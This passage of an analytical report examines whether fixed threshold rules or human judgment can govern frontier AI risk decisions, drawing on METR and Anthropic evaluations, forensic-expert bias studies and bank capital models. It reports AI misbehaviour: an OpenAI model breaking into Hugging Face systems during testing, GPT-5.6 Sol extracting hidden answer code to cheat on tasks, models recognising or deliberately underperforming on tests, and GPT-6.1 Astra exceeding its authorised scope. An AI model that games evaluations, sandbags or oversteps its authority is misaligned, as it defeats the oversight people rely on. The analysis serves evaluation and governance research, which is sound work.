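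The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was more than a near miss, because OpenAI's models reached a real company's systems. It showed that OpenAI's precautions during testing were inadequate, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI should already have classed a model as Critical. Until July, the absence of such an incident could have been mistaken for evidence that the precautions were sufficient. A rule that applied only to release decisions would not have prevented the break-in, which happened during testing.

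OpenAI can learn more from the incident about its reviewers' judgment if the reviewers wrote down, before July, how likely they thought a model was to reach outside systems during a test.

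## Immature measurements of AI capability

Companies get so little feedback from outcomes that their threshold calls depend heavily on tests. A mechanical rule combines the test scores but can't improve them, so if they are misleading, it reaches the same wrong conclusion every time. AI tests can mislead in at least four ways: their scores contain random error, they measure something other than the dangerous ability, they are too easy to tell strong models apart, or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A rule can tolerate considerable random error, but tests that are too easy and models that recognise tests can make the scores useless.

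### Random error near a cut-off

Suppose a model's true score on a hacking test is 48, and the company's rule counts any score of 50 or more as crossing the risk threshold. If the test has a standard error of 5, scores from repeated runs would form a bell curve around 48, and about 34% of them would be 50 or more, wrongly counting as a crossing. If the true score were 52, a single run would score below 50 equally often, and the crossing would be missed.

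Averaging more runs reduces false crossings if their errors are independent. The average of four runs has a standard error of 2.5 and gives a false crossing 21% of the time. With sixteen runs, the rate falls to about 5%. The rule also has to specify how to combine the scores. A company that used an equally mechanical rule, declaring a crossing whenever any one of the same four scores reached 50, would raise a false alarm about 82% of the time.

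A real measurement can fall close to a cut-off, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. The threshold is two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a single year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached it, and invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to check. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data.

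The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main measurement from METR's report of 5 November. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall best guess was a speed-up of about 2, and it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 possible. The benchmark figure would not trigger a rule with a cut-off of 2, but the overall guess might.

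Better data would not settle everything, because recent progress needs to be compared with 2018–2024 and METR used a later baseline. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives that baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. If progress had already sped up by then, the same data would show a larger multiple of the 2018–2024 pace. But METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so a rule that counted only AI's contribution would give a lower figure. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading the report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

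### Tests that measure something else

More data reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

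Much real work differs from these tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of them extremely unrealistic and cites differences that METR itself had listed. A computer can score every task, which rules out most work that calls for taste or judgment. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few punish mistakes. Someone planning an attack on a bank would face all of these difficulties.

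Data from inside AI companies suggests that the differences matter. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Yet GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week in METR's latest tests, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI and METR used different tasks and judged success differently. But a rule would probably be wrong if it treated a one-week horizon as proof that a model could do a week of any researcher's work.

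A single figure also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

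Safety tests can also fail to measure what they are meant to. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper that criticises tests based on how often a model refuses. A model that refuses every question about self-harm would score well, even though a person in distress needs a sympathetic answer. The paper also warns that a model may do well on test questions because they appeared in its training data. OpenAI tried Astra on newer software flaws for this reason.

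Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a proper scale, on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer means the same rise in temperature. This is a further difficulty for rules that add scores together, because a weighted sum assumes that a fixed number of points gained on one test always makes up for a fixed number lost on another. A cut-off on a single test can work without such a scale, as long as more dangerous models score higher and someone knows the score at which the danger begins.

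### Tests at their ceiling

Even a test of the right ability stops being informative once models solve nearly everything in it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but a model with far greater hacking ability would get the same score, so the result doesn't show how much more Astra can do than the test requires.

METR's time horizons have the same weakness. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Rerunning the same tasks would barely narrow that interval, so METR needed harder ones, and it added some in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are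 improving rapidly*, still warn in their full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Harder tasks also take more work to prepare, since someone has to time people doing them or estimate how long they would take.

A fixed rule gradually stops being informative as models approach the maximum score on the test it uses. Suppose a company decided in 2024 to require stronger safeguards for any model that scored at least 80% on a biology quiz. Once every new model scores above 90%, the rule requires stronger safeguards for all of them. That may be the right decision, but the quiz no longer helps the company tell which models need them. To make the rule informative again, the company would have to replace the quiz, which means abandoning the rule it fixed in advance.

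### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had released with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that monitor questions and answers and block dangerous ones, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 threshold as the point at which a model could significantly help people with only basic scientific or technical training to acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

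Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 met this description. But its policy required the stronger safeguards for any model that had crossed the threshold and, as Anthropic explained at the time, for any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic had been able to show that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below. Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

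Anthropic used the stronger safeguards on Opus 4 partly because of the test results and partly to practise using them. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to use them on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that they were necessary. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

So the company did not need an accurate measurement to act. When the tests were inconclusive, its policy placed the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe (an approach discussed in "Structured judgment as a middle course"). But the policy could not be applied mechanically, because it gave no number for "sufficiently far below". Two careful reviewers could look at the same scores for Opus 4 and disagree about whether the distance was sufficient.

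More time did not resolve the uncertainty. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results were not convincing evidence that it was high either. Anthropic admitted that capability levels set in advance had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected.

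The ambiguity was a problem even though Anthropic had erred on the side of caution. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for action. It had been able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, but some safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone, so Anthropic could not simply apply them whenever its tests were unclear.

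### A laboratory trial of uplift

A more direct test of uplift is whether novices do better in a laboratory with AI help. Anthropic said it had supported an extensive trial of this kind, but that the results remained ambiguous. The largest public trial shows how such results can be ambiguous.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had access to the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, attempting five tasks that together approximate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

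Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the trial's main endpoint. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial was too small, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

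Other results looked better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including 69% against 55% for growing cells, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success, or more than doubled it.

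If a company had decided beforehand that a doubling of success was the level that mattered, its answer would still depend on how the rule treated this uncertainty:

| Rule | Relevant figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed if the best estimate is at least 2 | 1.4 | Not crossed |
| Crossed if the whole interval is above 2 | 0.74 | Not crossed |
| Crossed unless the whole interval is below 2 | 2.62 | Crossed |

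All three rules are mechanical, so each would give the same answer no matter who applied it, but the data can't show which one the company should have chosen.

The trial came much closer to the danger than a quiz does, but participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project. They were also inexperienced at using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case, but they conclude that benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps in a laboratory, since leading models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks without clearly helping these novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, partly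 to cover the failed experiments and ambiguous images that earlier benchmarks may miss.

The models in the trial were also out of date by the time the results appeared. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. If a rule had required a laboratory trial before the company could conclude that a model had crossed the threshold, the company would have replaced the model before the results arrived.

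A later analysis suggests that this delay mattered. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They also corrected one of the trial's measurements. In the cloning task, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA before assembling them. The trial had recorded 56 members of the AI group as requesting the right pieces, but only 12 succeeded, so lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle. Laboratory notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

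The success rate for the practical step may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Bad advice from the models apparently explained more of the failures than the original figures suggested, and newer models might give better advice. Only another trial could show how much difference that would make.

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

The scorer of a hiring test normally knows whether a candidate has solved the problem, but it can be unclear whether an AI model has. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

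METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts. If it counts them as failures, the estimate is 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If it discards them, it loses all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate rises to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

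METR normally counts cheating as failure, so fixing that rule in advance would have produced 11.3 hours. A fixed rule would at least stop a company from choosing whichever analysis suited it, a problem discussed in "When interested parties do the scoring". But it wouldn't make the figure accurate, because a model that cheats on a task might also be able to complete it honestly. And if the question is whether a model can hack, breaking into a test's hidden files is evidence that it can.

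METR did not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Using holistic judgment was reasonable because the reviewers recognised that their main measurement had failed. But the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump in ability, which is one of the things a threshold should catch.

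METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that can tell it is being tested might act more safely than it would in normal use, or perform below its real ability. The evidence that models sometimes recognise tests is stronger than the evidence that they deliberately fail them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to check GPT-5's written reasoning for deliberate underperformance, which METR judged unlikely.

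Test awareness can also reverse the meaning of a result. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. This is a problem even for a rule that weights its inputs equally, because people must still know whether each input indicates more or less risk. A clean safety record could indicate either, since the model might be safer or might be hiding problems better.

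### Why noisy interviews did not defeat rules

A supporter of mechanical rules could reply that the older research also used poor measurements. Interviewers disagree about candidates and doctors about symptoms, yet formulas based on their ratings often predicted better than the experts did. If rules worked with those inputs, immature AI tests should not be a reason to reject rules.

This is a good reply for random error. In the earlier example of a psychologist judging job candidates, her validity was .38, her own model's was .54 and the best possible was .60. Suppose noisier ratings reduce the best possible validity to .48. If her match and consistency stay the same, her validity falls to .30 and her model's to .43. The model is still ahead because the psychologist works with the same noisy ratings and adds inconsistency of her own.

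The reply depends on a stable relationship between the ratings and the outcome. Candidates with better interview ratings were, on average, better workers, and this stayed true for new applicants. Job candidates also know they are being assessed, and many try to look better than they are. But employers could compare the scores with later job performance, so the measured validity already allowed for this.

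Once models reach a test's maximum score, their scores no longer reflect differences in ability. If three models all score 100%, the test adds the same amount to each model's total and doesn't help distinguish them, however useful it was for earlier models.

Test awareness can even reverse the relationship between score and ability. Suppose two models have true abilities of 45 and 70, and the cut-off is 50. The weaker model does its best and scores 45. The stronger one recognises the test, holds back, and scores 40. The rule clears both, and the more dangerous model looks safer. Repeating the test would not fix the error, because the stronger model would keep scoring 40. Unlike ordinary noise, which is unrelated to ability, this error may grow with ability, because more capable models may be better at recognising tests.

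Human reviewers have an advantage here only if they notice the problem. METR's staff noticed the cheating and set their estimates aside, which a rule using the standard score would not have done. A company could build some checks into a rule, for example by discarding any test on which a model scores above 95%, or by treating a result as inconclusive if reasonable scoring methods put it on different sides of the cut-off. These checks would catch a ceiling effect or a case like GPT-5.6 Sol, where the problem is visible in the scores, but not a model that quietly held back, because its score would look like a weaker model's. To detect holding back, reviewers would have to look at other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or its behaviour in ordinary use.

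## When interested parties do the scoring

Misleadingly low scores can come from the people who run a test as well as from a model that holds back on it. These people choose the tasks, the settings and the scoring method, and they work for a company that gains from releasing the model. This conflict of interest is often a reason to want a mechanical rule, because a company that fixes its rule in advance can't argue its way around an unwelcome result. Koessler and colleagues agree that a fixed limit on risk can prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but they warn that it may also give a company an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. Self-interest would then affect the rule's inputs instead of the conclusion.

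Courts and banks offer the best evidence on this problem, because both use fixed scoring systems whose inputs come from people with a stake in the result.

### Experts hired by one side

Twenty US states allow a court to confine a sex offender to a mental hospital after his prison sentence if he is still considered dangerous. Each side can hire an expert to assess him, often with two standard instruments. On the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), which runs from 0 to 40, the expert rates traits such as superficial charm. The Static-99R leaves less to judgment, because most of its points come from age and criminal record. Both scores are mechanical sums of the ratings, so any bias has to enter through the ratings.

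In one set of real cases, prosecution experts gave average PCL-R scores of about 24 and defence experts about 18, according to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges*. But lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out, so these experts might have disagreed no matter who had hired them.

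Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues ruled out this explanation in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by assigning experts to sides at random. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in both instruments if they came back a few weeks later to score some files for $100 each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the 108 who returned each spent about 15 minutes with a man posing as a lawyer. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He made mildly partisan remarks, for example that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and hinted at more paid work. All the experts then scored the same three files, and some scored a fourth.

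On each of the three main files, the prosecution group's PCL-R scores averaged about three points higher than the defence group's. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of that size means a random prosecution expert will give a higher score than a random defence expert about 73% of the time, rather than 50%. Among all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29%. Ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

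Psychologists use the term "adversarial allegiance" for this tendency of experts to favour the side that hired them. The effect was weaker on the Static-99R. The prosecution expert's score was more than two standard errors higher in 18% to 20% of pairs, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant in only one of the four cases, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013).

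The experts' experience, specialty and attitude to sex offenders did not predict their bias. When the researchers sent participants their results, most thought other people were the ones at risk. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

So a fixed formula for adding up the items did not protect the result, but more factual items helped. An AI company could follow this example by using tests that a computer can score rather than ratings by its own staff. But such tests leave out much of the work that requires judgment.

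People can interpret even an honest score in a biased way. To turn a Static-99R score into a likelihood of reoffending, an evaluator chooses one of four groups of past offenders to compare the offender with. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators by Caroline Chevalier and colleagues. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to use a routine sample of offenders and reoffending rates over five years, which make an offender look safer. Those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to use a high-risk sample and rates over ten years. Two experts could therefore agree on every item and still report very different risks to the court. The survey can't show whether working for one side changed the evaluators' views or lawyers hired people who already held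 them.

A company that measures uplift can similarly choose its baseline, and a model may help novices a great deal compared with the tools of 2021 but only a little compared with current ones. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses 2021 as the baseline. Here a fixed rule does protect against self-interest, because the company can't choose the baseline after seeing the results.

Independent raters may not settle a disagreement between opposing experts. In *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012), two independent raters rescored 44 offenders whom opposing experts had already scored. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the raters agreed with each other at .95, but with the prosecution experts at only .29 and the defence experts at .14. The raters' scores were higher than those of either side. They worked from files without interviewing anyone,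 so their scores may not have been more accurate than the experts'. Two outside evaluators of an AI model could likewise agree because they use the same method, and the midpoint between a company's estimate and a critic's is not necessarily close to the truth.

People who design an instrument have a stake in it. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three instruments for predicting reoffending, including the original Static-99. The correlation with reoffending was .37 in studies by the instruments' designers and .28 in studies by independent researchers. A company's report on how well its own threshold rule works deserves caution for the same reason.

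### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Regulators require more capital for riskier loans. Under the Basel II standard, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A fixed formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement. This closely resembles a mechanical rule for AI thresholds, because in both cases an interested party supplies the input and a formula determines the consequence.

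Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the fact that German regulators approved banks' models one group of loans at a time. Two banks could therefore lend to the same firm in the same year and both estimate its probability of default, while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank had to hold. Estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not, which reduced the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

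The banks' estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. If the formula had used the actual rates, the capital requirement for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. Estimates that had no effect on capital did not show the same bias. Banks even charged higher interest, on average, on the loans with the lower risk estimates, so they seem to have known that these loans were risky.

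The bias was greatest where banks had most to gain, for example when they were short of capital, and it was larger under a version of the rules that gave them more discretion. But the banks probably did not just lower their existing figures, because estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when a bank switched to the new system, and the underestimates were worse for loans issued afterwards. Behn and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible but think the most natural one is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements.

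The models that set capital were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, but they underestimated the risk of default. Much of the research in favour of mechanical rules measures accuracy by correlation, which would not have revealed that underestimate.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, also found that among 15 large banks that held shares of the same loans in the United States, those with less capital reported lower risk. Their estimates of the probability of default differed by as much as one percentage point, which could improve the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by up to 33%. The pattern remained after the study controlled for lasting differences between banks, so it can't be explained just by some banks always being more optimistic.

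These banks' bias varied with their need for capital, so a regulator could not have corrected it by adding the same amount to every estimate. The weaker banks' estimates were also less informative, since they explained less of the variation in the loans' interest rates. An AI company's scores could likewise become less reliable when it most needs to release a model, so an adjustment based on its earlier scores might be too small.

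The researchers could detect the bias because they could compare a bank's estimate with actual defaults or with another bank's estimate for the same borrower. AI companies seldom have either kind of check on a threshold call.

### Choosing which result to believe

A company can also get the answer it wants without skewing any individual score, by running a test several times and reporting only the lowest result. The earlier hacking test had a cut-off of 50 and a standard error of 5, so a single test would wrongly clear a model with a true score of 52 about 34% of the time. With four independent tests, that chance rises to 82%, and the reported score averages about 47.

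The company can get the same 82% without being dishonest, if it accepts any reassuring result but reruns a worrying one up to three times. Each rerun might seem sensible, because a surprising result can come from a faulty test. But so can a reassuring result, and in this example nobody checks those.

A rule can prevent such selection by fixing the number of tests and how to combine them. It does not help if the staff skew the scores. The table shows how often the model is wrongly cleared if the scoring is fair, and how often if the staff make every score three points too low:

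| Procedure | Fair scoring | Scores three points too low |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 34% | 58% |
| Lowest of four tests | 82% | 97% |
| Average of four tests | 21% | 66% |
| Average of sixteen tests | 5% | 79% |

Averaging more tests makes the rule safer if the scoring is fair, but less safe if scores are skewed downward, because it removes the random errors that would sometimes have pushed a skewed score back above the cut-off.

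Real evaluations involve many choices besides the number of tests. Staff decide which tools to give the model, how long to let it work, and when to stop looking for better ways to use it. How METR counted cheating, for example, made an enormous difference to its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that fixes its cut-off but not these choices can still greatly influence the result.

### Pressure at Anthropic

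Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind such company policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, described this pressure in February 2026. Anthropic's earlier policy had thresholds for advanced biological and chemical weapons capabilities and for automated AI research. Karnofsky wrote that declaring that a model had crossed one could have been extremely damaging to the company, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown that its competitors would not have had to match. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

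His description of the pressure is credible because it reflects badly on his employer, though it also supported the policy change he had championed. His assurance about the calls is weaker evidence. He knew far more about them than outsiders did, but the forensic experts also believed their own judgment was sound.

Karnofsky's account suggests that strict consequences can make honest measurement harder. The German banks' estimates fit this, because they were biased only where they determined capital. A company could reduce the pressure by making the consequences less automatic, as Anthropic has since done (see "When the decision-maker can rewrite the rule"). But a threshold with weaker consequences gives less protection when a model is dangerous.

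This pressure had a lot of room to affect the decision on the threshold for automated AI research. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used automated research tasks, such as training a language model, and a survey of its own staff. By Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, models had reached the ceiling of most of the automated tests, so the decision depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

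METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that one survey respondent had never directly said that Opus 4.6 had less than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR wrote its review assuming that Anthropic would correct its report to make this clear.

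Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but accused Anthropic of "marking their own homework". He objected that only 11 of the 16 had initially given a strong signal, and he saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process "is breaking down".

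Employees probably know better than anyone else what the work of an AI researcher requires. The direction of their bias is also hard to predict, because they may want their company's model to reach customers, doubt that a machine could replace them, or overrate a product they are proud of. But the forensic experts' scores shifted after a 15-minute meeting, and employees have much closer ties to the company whose model they are judging.

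A survey like this also needs a rule for unclear answers. If a company asks only the people with worrying answers to reconsider, it will correct errors in only one direction, just as it would if it reran only the worrying tests. Anthropic could avoid this problem by setting the questions beforehand, following up with everyone or no one, and having an outsider collect the answers anonymously.

Later in 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold either. It said the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers and had not caused the dramatic acceleration of AI progress that the threshold describes. METR's November estimate was close to the threshold. That estimate used later data, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's earlier call was biased, but the company is now close enough to the threshold that even a small bias could decide the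 answer.

### Calls that cost the company

AI companies sometimes make calls that go against their commercial interests. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Earlier examples are OpenAI classing GPT-6 Astra as Critical and Anthropic putting stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

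These decisions are good evidence that a company will not always find its own models safe. They are much weaker evidence that its scoring is unbiased, because a biased company would still catch the obvious cases. If the staff in the earlier example made every score three points too low, a single test would still flag a model with a true score of 60 about 92% of the time. The bias would matter mostly for models near the cut-off, where outsiders would find it hardest to notice.

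A company's interests also don't always favour release. An AI agent that exceeds its authority can drive away customers and attract regulators, especially after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. A company may therefore judge dangers that would quickly embarrass it more objectively than a small chance of a catastrophe that happens years later and can't be traced to its model.

### Outside evaluators

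Having outsiders do the scoring may not solve the problem, because the forensic experts were outsiders too. They did not work for the lawyer they met, and they had only a small fee and a hint of future work at stake. Outside evaluators of AI models may face a similar temptation if the company chooses them, pays them or decides whether to invite them back.

How much outsiders can find also depends on what the company lets them do:

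| Outsiders' access | What they can catch | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the company's report | Gaps in the argument | Results that the report leaves out |
| Examining the full test records | Selective reruns and scoring | Tests that the staff ran poorly |
| Running their own tests | Skewed scores | Abilities that take more time or better tools to find |

METR has done all three kinds of work. It reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, studied Anthropic's internal data and ran its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Brief outside evaluations are less useful. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, complained that outside testers of Opus 4.6 had no time for meaningful tests.

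Companies can give evaluators more time by embedding them, which means letting outside staff work inside the company for a long period. OpenAI has begun to do this. Embedded evaluators with enough access can see the tests the company abandoned or repeated as well as those it reports. But they may also come to identify with the colleagues they see every day, as experts can with the side that hired them.

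An AI regulator would have to check individual scores as well as approve the company's methods, for example by having a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. German regulators approved the banks' models before the banks could use them, and the estimates were still too low.

It would help if somebody other than the AI company chose the evaluators. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can approve the company's choice, but a regulator could assign evaluators itself. The regulator could also measure their allegiance by repeating Murrie's experiment. It would give many evaluators the same test records, tell a random half that they were working for the AI company and the rest that they were working for the regulator, and compare their scores.

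But careful outside scoring takes time. METR needed 11 weeks for its study of Anthropic, whereas OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after it first announced that the model might be Critical. Outsiders who get access only once a model is nearly ready will have to rush their work or delay the release, so embedded evaluators should start testing during training.

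## When the decision-maker can rewrite the rule

A rule can restrain a company's self-interest only while the company leaves the rule unchanged. The managers in the hiring study could ignore an applicant's test rating, but they could not change how the test worked. The German banks could not edit the formula that turned their estimates into capital requirements. AI companies write, apply and amend their own threshold policies. Unlike an override, which affects only one case, an amendment changes the rule for every later case, and the company is in compliance as soon as the amendment takes effect.

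### Choosing the criteria before seeing the case

People who choose their criteria after seeing the options can get the answer they want without misjudging any facts. Suppose one candidate for police chief scores 5 for street experience and 2 for education, and another scores 2 and 5. The first wins 12 to 9 if experience counts double, and the second wins by the same score if education does. Both formulas are defensible, so an evaluator who picks one after meeting the candidates can justify hiring either candidate.

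The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied this in three experiments, published in 2005 as *Constructed Criteria*. Participants assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief and rated how much various qualities mattered for it. They saw the same strengths in a man and a woman with the same description, but gave more importance to whatever strengths the man had. For the job of women's studies professor, they favored the woman. In the last experiment, some participants rated the criteria before they learned the candidate's gender and could not change those ratings afterwards. In this group, the preference for the man disappeared.

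*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports similar behaviour in six studies of hiring and college admissions. Participants inflated the value of whichever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which let them appear unbiased to themselves and to others.

The 2005 result has not held up well. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reran the first experiment together with a later one by the same researchers, replacing the small original samples with much larger ones. Uhlmann was a co-author. This time male evaluators slightly favoured the women, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and the candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Participants who considered themselves very objective did bend the criteria, but in the women's favour. Of the 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 predicted that male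 evaluators would prefer men.

The experiment on early commitment matters most for AI policies. Tierney and colleagues did not repeat it, but they reanalysed a large 2019 study by Charles Ebersole that tested the same idea on another subject. Parents and people who planned to have children read about two studies comparing day care with care at home. One had assigned children to groups at random, and the other had matched similar children statistically. Participants tended to dismiss whichever method had produced results they disbelieved. Those who had to say which method was better before they saw any results did not do this.

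That supports early commitment as a remedy for bias towards what people already believe, but it is much weaker evidence that commitment reduces bias towards what they want. Some participants believed that home care was better but used day care or planned to, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. They still judged the research by their beliefs rather than their hopes, so the experiment couldn't show whether early commitment reduces wishful thinking. An AI company's reviewers may have both biases, since they may sincerely believe that a model is safe and also want to release it. The court and bank studies show that a stake in the answer can shift scores, but none of these experiments shows that early commitment would prevent this.

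### Limits on discretion in Brazil

*Designing Gender Equity* (Mocanu, 2023) provides field evidence from a much larger setting, using more than 35 million official documents to reconstruct how Brazil's public sector hired people between 1980 and 2020. The 1988 constitution required government employers to hire impartially. Federal employers complied at once and state governments only much later, so Mocanu could compare the same occupations under both systems. The reform cut the gap between men's and women's chances of getting a federal job by about 44%.

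The constitution did not say how to be impartial, so employers changed their procedures in different ways:

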